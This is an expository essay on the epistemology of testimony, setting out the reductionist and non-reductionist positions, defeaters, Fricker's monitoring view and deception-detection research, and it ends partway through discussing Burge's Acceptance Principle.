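# Testimony and independent evidence: when a source's word needs checking

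## What testimony is and what would justify believing it

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy concerned with when and why people are justified in believing what others tell them. Testimony in this sense includes a neighbour's remark about the weather and the contents of a chemistry textbook, as well as statements made in court. Philosophers have argued at least since the eighteenth century, when David Hume and Thomas Reid took opposite sides, over whether a person needs evidence beyond a source's word to reasonably believe it.

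Nick Leonard introduces the dispute with two cases in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the first, a fan who missed last night's match hears from a friend that his team won. She is a sports reporter, he knows her to be highly reliable, and he has no reason to doubt her today. In the second, a stranger tells him the same thing. He has no idea whether the stranger usually tells the truth, and no particular reason to suspect a falsehood. He is clearly justified in believing the friend, but it is much harder to say whether he is justified in believing the stranger.

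Whether the fan hears about the match from his friend or from the stranger, he didn't see it himself, and either speaker may well be right. The difference is that he knows his friend has a track record and follows sport for a living, while he knows nothing like that about the stranger.

He has less reason to believe the stranger, but he has some, since people rarely have much to gain by lying about a score. Jonathan Adler, in an earlier entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), lists sports scores with the time and the weather as matters on which speakers have little motive to deceive. To isolate how much a speaker's word alone can justify, Adler picked out "core cases", in which a single speaker utters a single sentence, has no special expertise or professional duty to be accurate, and is unknown to the hearer. The stranger roughly fits.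 The friend doesn't, because she has expertise and a professional duty to be accurate, and the hearer knows her. That makes her easy to believe, but it also means her case shows little about the force of a speaker's word alone. Adler concedes that hearers usually know something even about strangers. A traveller who asks for directions can usually tell at once whether the person answering is a local.

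### Testimony, and how much rests on it

Testimony is any spoken or written statement that a speaker offers as true and that someone may believe because the speaker made it. Here, "speaker" includes writers, and the "hearer" is whoever has to decide whether to believe the statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes testimony as happening whenever one person tells something to someone else.

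Telling someone something differs from giving them evidence for it. Adler borrows an example from Kant, in which a man with no plan to travel packs a suitcase in front of an acquaintance. The man has deliberately created misleading evidence but told the acquaintance nothing. Had he said "I am leaving town", he would have invited the acquaintance to believe him and taken on responsibility for the truth of what he said.

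Philosophers disagree about what else the definition should contain. C. A. J. Coady proposed in 1992 that a statement is testimony only if it really is evidence for what it states, comes from someone with the competence to state it truly, and addresses people who need evidence on an open question. One objection is that a man notorious for talking nonsense about the human body seems to testify when he announces that people spontaneously combust all the time, even though nobody who knows him gains any evidence from it. Elizabeth Fricker prefers a definition with no restriction on subject matter or on how the speaker came by the claim. Her definition is better here because a hearer has to find out whether a speaker is competent, so competence should not be part of the definition. Jennifer Lackey would also count what a hearer reasonably takes from an act of communication, whatever the speaker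 intended. On her account, someone who overhears the sports reporter talking to a colleague can also learn the score by testimony.

People learn a great deal of what they know from testimony. A person knows her own date of birth only through testimony, because she can't remember being born and her birth certificate is itself written testimony. Adler's examples include the geography of the world and the circulation of the blood. Many people know that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but hardly any of them have examined an ulcer. Hume thought that trust in testimony had to rest on experience, but he still wrote that there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". If people could believe only the claims they had confirmed in person, they would lose most of what they know about history, other countries and their own bodies.

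### Justification, knowledge and defeaters

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. If a reporter misreads her notes and tells a fan that his team won when it lost, the fan is still reasonable to believe her.

Knowledge requires more than a true and reasonable belief. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, which Leonard retells, Wilma has long known Fred to be a highly reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version Fred knows this. In the other he makes it up for his own reasons, which he has never done before, and Barney happens to have been there anyway. Fred seems equally sincere in both versions, and Wilma is equally careful. Her belief is true in both and reasonable by any standard she could apply herself. But it would be odd to say that she *knows* where Barney was when her only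 informant invented the story. Goldberg also argues that philosophers who tie justification to the reliability of the process behind a belief should count Fred's part in that process as well as Wilma's. That may be right, but it doesn't help Wilma decide what to believe, since she cannot tell which version she is in.

Hearers can also lose justification that they had. A defeater is a reason to think that a report is false or that its source is unreliable on this occasion. The standard division, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, depends on what the reason attacks:

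- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner comes by and tells her that there are no sheep in it.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the ground for the claim. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may be red all the same, but the visitor has lost his reason for thinking so.

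When the ground for a belief is somebody's word, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the speaker, which does not by itself show that what the speaker said is false. If the fan reads in a newspaper that his team lost, he has a reason to think the stranger's report is false. If he learns instead that the stranger tells everyone their team won, to cheer them up, he has no reason left to believe the report and still doesn't know who won.

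Mary and the factory visitor both got their defeaters by testimony, which can itself be challenged. In a well-known example from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, a witness sees Tom Grabit slip a library book under his coat and leave. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. If the witness heard only this, he would have good reason to doubt what he saw. But the mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. If he learned this too, he could return to his original belief. This is why philosophers ask whether any *undefeated* defeater remains.

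Leonard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, separates doubts that the hearer actually has (psychological defeaters) from doubts that the hearer ought to have given the evidence (normative defeaters). Simion, in *Defeat*, objects that an unfounded doubt can stop someone from believing but cannot take away justification. She describes a sexist scientist, Bill, who stops listening whenever a woman talks about science. His colleague Mary, a leading expert, presents him with conclusive evidence that his experiment was seriously flawed, but he takes in none of it and goes on believing his result. Bill feels no doubt, yet his belief is no longer justified, and his prejudice does not weaken Mary's testimony. Simion's other example is a doctor near retirement who has stopped reading the research and still believes that stress causes ulcers.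 Nobody has told him he is wrong, but he could easily have found out, and as a doctor he should have.

Unlike Simion, Michael Bergmann holds that a person who believes, however irrationally, that her grounds are no good is no longer justified in relying on them. His view has some merit, since it is strange to call a belief reasonable when the believer herself thinks it is not. But if a defeater is a *reason* for doubt, Simion's treatment fits better. Otherwise a hearer's prejudice, if strong enough, could make any speaker unworthy of belief.

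### Three things called checking

A hearer who wants more than the speaker's word can look for an independent check, meaning evidence about the report or its source that does not rest on that source's word. People use "checking" for several activities, and independence means something slightly different in each.

The most direct check is to confirm the claim itself. Suppose Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas, and then a card arrives from Joan with an Arkansas postmark. As Adler observes, the hearer now depends far less on Mary. The card is independent of Mary because it would probably not have come if she had made the story up. We can test any supposed confirmation by asking whether it would look just the same if the speaker were wrong. A second fan who repeats what the stranger told him fails this test. So does buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline, an example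 from Wittgenstein that Hauptli notes in *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*.

Evidence can look independent of a source's word even though the source arranged it. In Gilbert Harman's example, a man named Donald says he is going to Italy for the summer, and goes. As a prank, he then has a friend post letters from San Francisco in which Donald claims to be there. The postmark seems to confirm his claim.

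Evidence can be independent of one source and still depend on testimony. If another journalist was at the match and reports the same result, her report is an independent check on the friend's, but the fan is still taking somebody's word.

Confirming a source's record requires evidence about reports other than the one in question. Leonard imagines a friend who announces that he has a new puppy. Anyone who has known him long enough could have visited after each such announcement and seen the animal. The check on those past reports must be independent of the source, so a tipster's own list of his winning tips does not count. The record also has to cover the right subject, because most people are very reliable about which music they like, but some of them are much less reliable about politics. Fred's record was excellent when he lied to Wilma, so even a carefully compiled good record does not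 guarantee that the present report is true.

That leaves watching the speaker for signs of error or deceit, such as hesitation or an obvious motive to mislead. Fricker argues that hearers who don't do this are gullible. The hearer sees and hears these signs for herself, so in that sense they don't rest on the speaker's word, unlike an assurance such as "trust me". But the speaker still produces many of them. A speaker may show none, as in Fred's case, and a practised liar can control much of what the hearer sees.

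It is also unclear how well people spot false reports. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber both read social psychology as showing that people are poor at it, while Dan Sperber, and Paul Harris and colleagues, have argued from other evidence that hearers do better. If Michaelian and Shieber are right, a hearer who noticed nothing wrong has learned little about whether the report is true. Hearers can reject some false reports without assessing the speaker. Adler's example is a report of a snowstorm in Miami Beach last July, which any hearer can reject from what she already knows about Florida.

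### Whether a check is needed, and what it adds

Whether a hearer needs independent evidence at all is a different question from how much it adds when she has it. *Social Epistemology*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, presents "whether" and "how much" as separate parts of what is arguably the field's fundamental question, but people often shift from one to the other when they argue.

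Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons that do not themselves rest on testimony, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe by default so long as there is no undefeated defeater. Neither position settles how useful a given check is. A non-reductionist can say that the fan was justified in believing the stranger and also that watching a recording of the match would leave him much better placed. A reductionist can require evidence and still find that the evidence on offer, such as a second copy of the newspaper, adds nothing. The usefulness of checks therefore does not support reductionism, and checks can be useful even though people mostly manage without them.

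Justification comes in degrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Peter Graham holds that testimony can quite easily give a belief *some* justification, but he wants more before he will call the belief justified outright. A stranger's word might then provide some justification but not enough, and a modest check could make up the difference. Coady, Tyler Burge and Graham all argue in different ways that there are reasons to trust testimony which do not depend on experience, but none of them generally requires a hearer to base her belief on those reasons.

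How strict a requirement to check testimony would be depends on what kind of checking could satisfy it. Adler points out that in ordinary conversation, hearers can seldom do anything serious to check a speaker's reliability or sincerity. If they had to investigate each report, nearly everyone would fail the requirement several times a day. It would be far milder if long experience of a friend, or general knowledge of when people have a motive to lie, could meet it. Even the stranger's report of the match might then pass.

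## The demand for independent reasons

Hume gave the classic statement of the demand for independent reasons in *Of Miracles*, section X of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that we trust witnesses only because we have observed that people tend to tell the truth, and have seen "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". In his view, we can't work out by reason alone that reports tend to match events; we learn it from experience, as we learn that fire consumes wood.

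Hearers learn from experience that people remember things fairly well, that most speakers incline towards the truth, and that liars feel ashamed when caught. They also learn to be wary when witnesses contradict one another, stand to gain, hesitate, or protest too loudly. Hume gives the example of village gossip. When two young people of similar station are seen together twice, the neighbours say they will marry, and sensible people ignore such talk until better evidence confirms it. Hume made these points while arguing about miracles, but his view of testimony doesn't depend on that argument.

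Scholars disagree about what Hume thought this experience supports. C. A. J. Coady reads him as saying that we sort reports into kinds, note how often each kind has turned out true, and infer that the next report of a kind that has usually been true is true as well. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, agrees that Hume was a reductionist but thinks Coady misidentifies the kinds. On Faulkner's reading, the hearer judges the speaker, and can often tell from knowing what people are like whether this person, speaking in this way, is saying something because it happened.

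O'Brien once read Hume as a reductionist too, but he rejects that reading in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony*. His main evidence is a passage in the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* about the belief that Caesar died in the senate house. Readers of history hold that belief firmly, though none of them has checked the long line of copyists and printers who handed it down. O'Brien takes Hume to be describing default trust, which a reader suspends when something looks suspicious, as a reported miracle does. He admits that one of Hume's letters is a problem for this interpretation. In it, Hume tells a critic that other people's experience becomes a man's own only through the credit he gives to testimony, and that this credit "proceeds from his own experience of human nature". O'Brien argues that this can be read as default trust, but he calls his interpretation a rational reconstruction.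 The plainer reading puts a person's own experience first, and most later writers have taken Hume that way.

### What reductionists require

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis that modern reductionists share goes by the name *Positive Reasons*. On this thesis, a hearer can justifiably accept someone's word when, and only when, she meets two conditions:

- (a) she has positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons do not in the end rest on testimony;
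- (b) she has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

Non-reductionists accept (b) and think it is enough, so the dispute is about (a). The fan who hears last night's score from a stranger satisfies (b), but whether he satisfies (a) depends on what counts as a positive reason, and reductionists disagree about that.

*Global reductionists* want evidence about testimony in general. Applied to the match, the inference they have in mind runs:

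1. The stranger said that the team won.
2. Most of what people say is true.
3. So the team won.

*Local reductionists* want evidence about this speaker on this subject now. The fan's friend, the sports reporter, fits their pattern easily:

1. My friend said that the team won.
2. My friend usually speaks the truth, especially about sport and in conversations like this one.
3. So the team won.

In both inferences, the fan knows the first premise by hearing the words. He is supposed to know the second by remembering how earlier reports turned out, and he infers the conclusion from the two. This is called a "reduction" because the justification comes entirely from perception, memory and inference, not from any source special to testimony. The hearer doesn't have to go through these steps each time someone speaks. Pritchard (2004), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that reductionists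 ask only that the hearer be able to offer such grounds, which doesn't take much sophistication.

The second premise of the global inference, that most assertions are true, is hard to establish. Any one person has checked only a small part of what she has been told, and Coady argues that she could widen the sample only by trusting more testimony. Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that the generalisation is also neither sufficient nor necessary for trusting any given assertion. Even if most assertions are true, a particular one may come from somebody who was badly placed to see what happened. And a notoriously inaccurate man can still be trusted about what he had for breakfast.

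Fricker's weaker, local version requires only that a hearer can sometimes get independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance. For Fricker, a trustworthy speaker is both sincere and competent. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true.

Fricker uses "if ... would" in defining competence so that it is a fact about the speaker that the hearer can learn without first knowing whether the claim is true. This keeps evidence for the claim separate from evidence about its source. If a competent speaker were simply one whose statement is true, a fan who had already watched a recording of the match could certify anyone who gave the right score as competent, including somebody who was guessing. The fan would be relying on the recording, and the speaker's word would add nothing.

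How strict clause (a) is also depends on how we read "testimony" at the end of it. Fricker counts a generalisation about a speaker as non-circular if the hearer can establish it without relying on *that speaker's* word. Pritchard accordingly defines local reductionism as requiring independent grounds, which can be testimony from somebody else, and bans testimony only in the global version. Suppose the fan trusts the reporter only because a colleague vouched for her. He meets Pritchard's local requirement but fails Positive Reasons as the Stanford entry states it. Pritchard objects that the looser requirement only postpones the problem, since the colleague's word now needs support. Fricker answers that nobody has to justify all testimony at once. She grants that everyone builds a first picture of the world by simple trust, and she asks what an adult who already has that picture should do with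 the next report.

### The charge of gullibility

The main argument for clause (a) is that the standard for believing testimony would be too lenient without it. In an example from Fricker's later work, a reader finds a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. She has no reason to think the claim false and no particular reason to distrust the author. If clause (b) were enough, she could reasonably believe the claim, but believing it seems irresponsible.

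A non-reductionist can handle this case fairly easily. Anybody who has used the internet knows that anonymous websites contain a lot of nonsense, and this knowledge is a reason for doubt. The reader therefore has a defeater, so non-reductionism does not license her belief.

Jennifer Lackey argues that having no defeater, or reason to doubt a report, isn't enough to justify believing it. In her example, someone walking home from work sees a group of aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder knows nothing about how aliens use notebooks, so she has no defeater. But she also has no reason to think that the aliens are sincere, that they aren't being ironic, or that the marks mean in their language what they would mean in hers. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe the notebook and that hearers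 need positive reasons to accept testimony. She is not a reductionist, though, because she doesn't think those reasons provide all of the justification.

Some non-reductionists don't share the intuition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can reply that the finder may believe the notebook until there is reason to doubt it, and that it is also a vice to distrust people without cause. Christopher Green offers a more interesting reply by building the same case for eyesight. Someone suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place, looking at objects through what appears to be a window. For all she knows, it is a television screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without first collecting evidence that they work here, we need a reason why the finder may not believe the notebook.

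Green's parallel is a good one, but it may persuade people in the wrong direction, since many readers will feel that the stranded traveller ought to be careful too. Much of the notebook's oddness also comes from doubt about whether it is in English at all, which is a doubt about understanding the message rather than trusting its writer. The notebook is therefore a weak basis for a general rule about how to treat speakers whom one understands perfectly well.

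Another argument for requiring more of testimony than of perception is that speakers can lie, while objects such as trees cannot. Robert Audi adds that even a speaker who doesn't lie chooses what to mention. Green answers that people can deceive the eyes too, by planting fake objects. In Kant's example, a man misleads observers by packing a suitcase for a journey he does not plan to make. A reductionist can reply that deceit is always a risk in testimony but only occasionally in perception. Green denies that it is always a risk in testimony, because a reliable robot with no free will could testify, and people sometimes answer too quickly to have made anything up.

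Peter Graham responds to a more ambitious version of the argument, which holds that free choice makes speakers unpredictable in a way that trees are not. He replies that if this were true, reductionism would fail too, because no amount of evidence about a speaker could show that she was likely to be honest. If free choices are predictable, a hearer can depend on speakers much as she depends on her surroundings, and the contrast with perception disappears.

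These exchanges are mostly about whether deception is possible, which is probably the wrong question. Hardly anyone plants fake objects, but on some subjects people say false things all the time. Fricker argues from frequency. If a significant share of things of one kind lack some feature, it is unreasonable to conclude that a thing has the feature merely because it is of that kind. We know from common sense that false statements are quite common, so the fact that somebody said something is not a good enough reason by itself to believe it. Green's fake objects don't undermine this argument. But the argument is weaker on subjects where false statements are rarer, and it gives little reason to doubt a stranger who tells you the time.

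### Watching the speaker

Fricker says that a hearer must always assess the speaker to avoid gullibility. The hearer has to be disposed to notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond to them, but she doesn't have to vet the speaker as an intelligence service would. Most of this assessment is unconscious. If asked afterwards why she believed someone, the hearer may only be able to say "Well, she seemed perfectly normal", and Fricker accepts that as a defence.

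In making this assessment, the hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless she sees signs of deceit. She may also assume that the speaker is competent, but only on subjects where nearly everyone is right, such as their own names, where they work, what they ate this morning and the familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects she needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. For example, she may assume that a stranger is competent to say whether he was at the match last night, but not to explain why the team keeps losing. Fricker notes that people reasonably want to see credentials when the answer matters a great deal.

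Fricker distinguishes her view from non-reductionism, though the two can sound alike because her hearer also believes strangers by default. She argues that a right to believe must excuse the hearer from doing anything. Her defaults don't do this, because they are rules for carrying out an assessment that the hearer must make anyway.

Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argued that this advantage is not unique to Fricker's view. A non-reductionist, who holds that we may believe testimony by default, can also require hearers to stay alert to defeaters. Fricker had already objected to this kind of position in 1994, arguing that a duty to keep looking for warning signs barely differs from a duty to assess the speaker. She returned to the subject in *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony* (2006). The Internet Encyclopedia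 of Philosophy entry suggests that, after this exchange, the two sides may disagree only about who gets to use the label "anti-reductionist".

In face-to-face talk about everyday matters, a hearer who follows Fricker and one who follows Goldberg and Henderson will probably watch the same speakers for the same signs and believe the same things, but they would explain their beliefs differently. For Fricker, what the hearer knows and notices about the speaker *supports* the belief. For Goldberg and Henderson, the speaker's word supports it, and alertness is only a condition of being allowed to rely on that word.

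The two explanations have different implications when a reader has no cues to assess. A page of anonymous text on a technical subject has no tone of voice or facial expression, so even a very alert reader can notice nothing. If alertness plus the absence of defeaters is enough, she may believe the page. On Fricker's account she may not, because people are often wrong about the subject and she knows nothing about this author's competence. The difference also matters if people turn out to be bad at noticing cues, since a reductionist could then lose the reason for believing testimony, while a non-reductionist would lose a safeguard.

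### Directions from a stranger

Critics of local reductionism describe a case in which a hearer appears to be justified in believing what she is told, even though she appears to have no reasons for believing it. A traveller arrives in a new country and asks a stranger in the street where her hotel is. He tells her it is three blocks down the road. Surely she may believe him. But she knows next to nothing about him, and very little about whether people there answer such questions honestly. If only an inference from what he said to what is true could justify her belief, that inference looks too weak to do so.

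According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tim Kenyon replies that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still draw on the context. Faulkner's example shows how much context there can be. A tourist asks a passer-by the way to the cathedral. The passer-by isn't hurrying, looks at home in these streets, answers with confidence, repeats the directions and leaves with a smile. The tourist may have some view about how reliable local directions are in general, but what he sees gives him more reason to believe her.

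Smith makes a stronger claim in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*: hearers can't help drawing on memories, summaries of past experience and other background beliefs whenever they take someone's word, so no one ever believes on the strength of the word alone. He regards this as a strong reason to modify or reject non-reductionism. That may go too far, because other beliefs can shape a belief without being needed to justify it. A non-reductionist could accept Smith's psychological claim and still say that the traveller would have been justified with less background.

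Kenyon's reply does seem to work for directions, but it also makes clause (a) much easier to satisfy. If a calm manner and a familiar kind of question are reasons enough, nearly every ordinary hearer has them, and the requirement excludes little beyond blogs and notebooks. Perhaps a sensible reductionist should want this result. But then it can't be true that non-reductionism permits people to believe almost anything, since the two views permit almost the same beliefs in everyday conversation.

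Context helps less when the hearer does not yet know what to look for. Axel Gelfert has argued on this ground that local reductionism is unstable. Fricker allows simple trust during a person's early development and demands assessment afterwards, but adults repeatedly become beginners again. When they train in a new academic field, learn a language or move to an unfamiliar culture, they have to learn new standards for telling who is reliable. In O'Brien's example, a beginner at wine has to take other people's word that Jancis is a good judge, and then Jancis's word about what is in the glass. Only after a good deal of this can he tell when a restaurant's boast about its claret is unfounded.

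A reductionist may answer that the beginner does have evidence of a sort. He can observe that Jancis has a reputation to lose and that other experienced wine tasters defer to her. Much of this evidence itself comes from what people say. It satisfies Pritchard's version of the local requirement, but the stricter version still faces a difficulty.

### How well hearers spot lies

In her account of monitoring, Fricker claimed that few of us are expert at dissembling, so a speaker's manner very frequently gives insincerity away. Psychologists have tested how well people detect it. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had to sort lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. On average the judges got 54% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the statements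 are lies. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) used research on deception detection to argue against Fricker. He argued that monitoring and blind trust are equally reliable at producing true beliefs, and that the beliefs they produce are equally *sensitive*. A belief is sensitive if the hearer would have withheld it had the report been false.

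A rough calculation with the averages above shows how this could be. Suppose that of 1,000 statements a person hears, 50 are lies and the rest are true. If she believes everything, 95% of her new beliefs are true. If she believes only the statements she judges honest, and judges as well as the average participant, she accepts about 580 truths and 27 lies. Just under 96% of her new beliefs are then true, but she has rejected about 370 true statements. Her beliefs also aren't very sensitive, because she would still believe a liar slightly more than half the time. The figure of 50 lies is invented, and people may well be less suspicious in ordinary life than when an experimenter has asked them to look for liars. But as long as lies are rare, a person who is poor at detecting them can't do much better by trying than by believing everything.

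Michaelian accepts a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need independent reasons to believe testimony, but rejects her argument that they have them. Although these positions together could imply that nobody knows anything by testimony, his conclusion is less pessimistic because people discover lies by other means outside the laboratory. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked people to recall a lie they had uncovered. Participants had mostly learned of it from third parties, physical evidence or a confession, often long afterwards. These independent checks tend to come too late to help a hearer who must decide now. Joseph Shieber argues similarly from the psychological evidence that if justification depends on being good at spotting falsehood, people have much less of it than they suppose.

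Fricker has more ways to respond than this suggests. The experiments concern sincerity, and she never claimed that hearers can detect honest mistakes by watching the speaker. To judge whether a sincere speaker is mistaken, hearers rely on knowing which subjects people tend to get right. Even her default in favour of sincerity rests on the claim that nearly all utterances that *seem* sincere are sincere, which could be true because most people are honest most of the time. A hearer who knows that has a positive reason to believe what she is told. But that reason is a generalisation about what people say on a class of subjects, and watching the speaker contributes little to it. Relying on it moves Fricker part of the way back towards global reductionism.

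Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, defend the idea that hearers are on their guard, but with a broader notion of what that involves. They argue that communication would not have lasted if it had regularly harmed hearers, so people must have ways of protecting themselves from misinformation. Watching faces is a small part of this. Hearers also keep track of who has been reliable and compare what they hear with what they already believe. A judge in a typical lie-detection experiment can do neither, because the speaker is a stranger and the judge knows nothing about what is being described.

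Replying to Michaelian in 2013, Sperber went further and argued that speakers are honest largely *because* hearers are vigilant. Hume's remark about liars feeling ashamed when caught fits well with this, since vigilant hearers are the ones who catch them. The calculation above holds the number of lies fixed at 50 whether or not anyone is paying attention. If Sperber is right, that number would presumably rise once hearers stopped checking. This would be a good reason for hearers as a group to stay vigilant. It is a weaker reason to say that each hearer must be vigilant before she may believe anything, because a careless hearer among careful ones will also hear mostly the truth.

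## Accepting a speaker's word without independent reasons

Non-reductionists reject clause (a) of *Positive Reasons*, the demand that a hearer have reasons for trusting the speaker that don't themselves rest on testimony. In its place they put a thesis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *Presumptive Right*:

- A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

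The hearer's right to believe the speaker is presumptive because the hearer has it from the start and loses it only when a good reason for doubt turns up. So the fan may believe the stranger's report of the match even if he can think of no reason to trust the stranger. Goldberg and Henderson's version also requires the hearer to stay alert to reasons for doubt.

Most adults have plenty of evidence about whom to believe, and non-reductionism applies to them too. As Perrine explains in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, the non-reductionist claims that a belief based on testimony has some support that doesn't come from this evidence. Many contemporary non-reductionists hold that every such belief has this support, and that it is enough for knowledge. Peter Graham holds the milder view that testimony easily provides some justification, but not always enough.

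Laurence BonJour's work on clairvoyance suggests an argument that Presumptive Right is an unstable compromise. BonJour considers a man with a reliable clairvoyant power who believes what it shows him. The man would not be justified if he had strong evidence that the belief was false or the power unreliable. BonJour thinks he also isn't justified if he has no evidence that the power works. In the parallel argument about testimony, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, anyone who accepts that evidence against a speaker can destroy a hearer's justification should also deny justification to a hearer who has no evidence for the speaker.

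Christopher Green answers with the law of fraud. A victim can claim "justified reliance" without having had evidence of the fraudster's honesty, but not if the victim had good reason to doubt it. This shows that the compromise is coherent, but not much more, since courts must also decide whether the liar or the victim should bear the loss, and they may protect trusting people for reasons unrelated to how well supported their beliefs were. But the clairvoyance example is a poor analogy for testimony anyway, because most people have good reason to doubt that clairvoyance exists. The man in that example therefore probably has a defeater, and a non-reductionist can agree that he isn't justified.

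### Reid on trust in childhood

Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher who opposed Hume on this question, argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He thought they don't learn this trust from experience, and that they also have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

Reid's evidence was the way trust changes with age. If people came to believe testimony by reasoning from experience, small children would believe very little of what they heard, and their trust would grow as they learned more. He thought the opposite was obvious, and wrote that credulity is "strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience". *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* presents this tendency as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people learn to override as they grow up. Adults differ in when they override it, so two of them may respond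 differently to the same report.

If Reid is right that children naturally believe what they are told, he has explained where trust comes from, but he hasn't yet shown that it is justified. Babies also naturally put whatever they find into their mouths, so a tendency can be natural without being a good one to follow.

Reid defends trust in testimony by comparing it with perception. In a part of his *Inquiry* reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he says that belief in what we perceive comes from instinct. He can't prove that the tree in front of him exists, any more than he can prove the axiom that two quantities equal to a third are equal to each other. He accepts both because of the way he is made. For Reid, such beliefs come from nature, as reason does, and have as much authority as reason. If that is a good enough defence of trusting our eyes, a similar one should be available for trusting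 other people.

Reid himself later acknowledged that we rely on a person's authority when we believe testimony, but not when we believe our senses. Green tries to show that this difference doesn't matter by imagining little people who operate our sense organs and send us messages by causing the usual sensations. He argues that our beliefs about our surroundings would be supported in the same way as before. But the little people might have interests of their own, and speakers' interests are a large part of why testimony seems to need more support than perception.

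The tendency to believe what others say is useful only among people who mostly tell the truth, so Reid also needs a tendency to tell the truth. Without it, small children's trust would show only that they are gullible. Hume also relied on people's tendency to tell the truth, but he required a hearer to have observed it for herself. On Reid's view, she only needs to live among people who have it.

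### Young children

Small children are a problem for reductionists for the same reason that Reid found them useful. A three-year-old whose father says there is soup for lunch seems justified in believing him, but she hasn't lived long enough to check many of his statements and conclude he is reliable. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a five-year-old learns from his father that Australia is a large country that occupies a whole continent. The boy could perhaps reason that his father has usually been right before, but he could not have reached his first beliefs from testimony that way, because he had no earlier testimony to reason from.

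James Van Cleve, a reductionist, accepts that children go through a credulous phase in which they believe nearly everything they hear without good grounds for thinking it true. He says these beliefs are justified only pragmatically, because it is useful for children to believe what they hear. This is consistent, but it means that a child who correctly gives her own name and address is not justified in believing either.

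Fricker replies by making an exception for the early years of simple trust, when children are justified in believing what they hear as long as they have no reason to doubt it (a defeater). This makes her view more plausible, but it concedes that testimony can justify a belief without independent reasons, so she has to explain why it stops doing so later. The obvious explanation is that adults know how often people lie and make mistakes, but a non-reductionist can treat that knowledge as a source of defeaters.

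### Burge's argument from intelligibility

Tyler Burge tried to derive the right to believe testimony from the nature of reason, without relying on observations about what people are like. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he defended his Acceptance Principle. Under this principle, a person who understands a claim that someone presents as true is entitled to accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to.

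An "entitlement", in Burge's sense, is a right to rely on an ability, such as sight or memory, without being able to prove that it is reliable. The ability must still be reliable in normal conditions, as Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*. An entitlement is therefore a kind of justification in the broad sense, although Burge used "justification" only for support that involves reasons.

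Burge's argument, as Graham (2016) reconstructs it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, since only a being with beliefs, intentions and reasons can express a claim.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth. Such a being has mostly true beliefs, corrects its errors, and doesn't make claims on matters about which it is not competent.
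3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth.
4. So a hearer is entitled to accept a message she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

Each sign can sometimes mislead. Burge claims only that a hearer may rely on a sign when nothing suggests that something is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human beings, so it would apply equally to a Martian or, in Graham's phrase, "an intelligent blob".

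The weak point is the second premise. Even if rational beings have mostly true beliefs, they may not report them truthfully, because lying is sometimes in a person's interest and a clever liar seems perfectly rational. Burge replied that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be doing what is best for himself, but he is using his reason against that function, so he isn't *fully* rational. Burge thinks we may presume that a rational being is fully rational until we have evidence that he isn't.

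Graham has three doubts about this reply. The first is that things often don't perform their function reliably. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, and a rabbit's sense of danger may make it run from nothing more often than from a predator. So even if reason's function is to present the truth to other people, rational beings might do so only some of the time.

The second concerns honest speakers. People learn much of what they tell each other at least partly through perception, and Burge himself came to think that perception isn't necessarily reliable, even in normal conditions. If so, honest reports of what people saw aren't necessarily reliable either.

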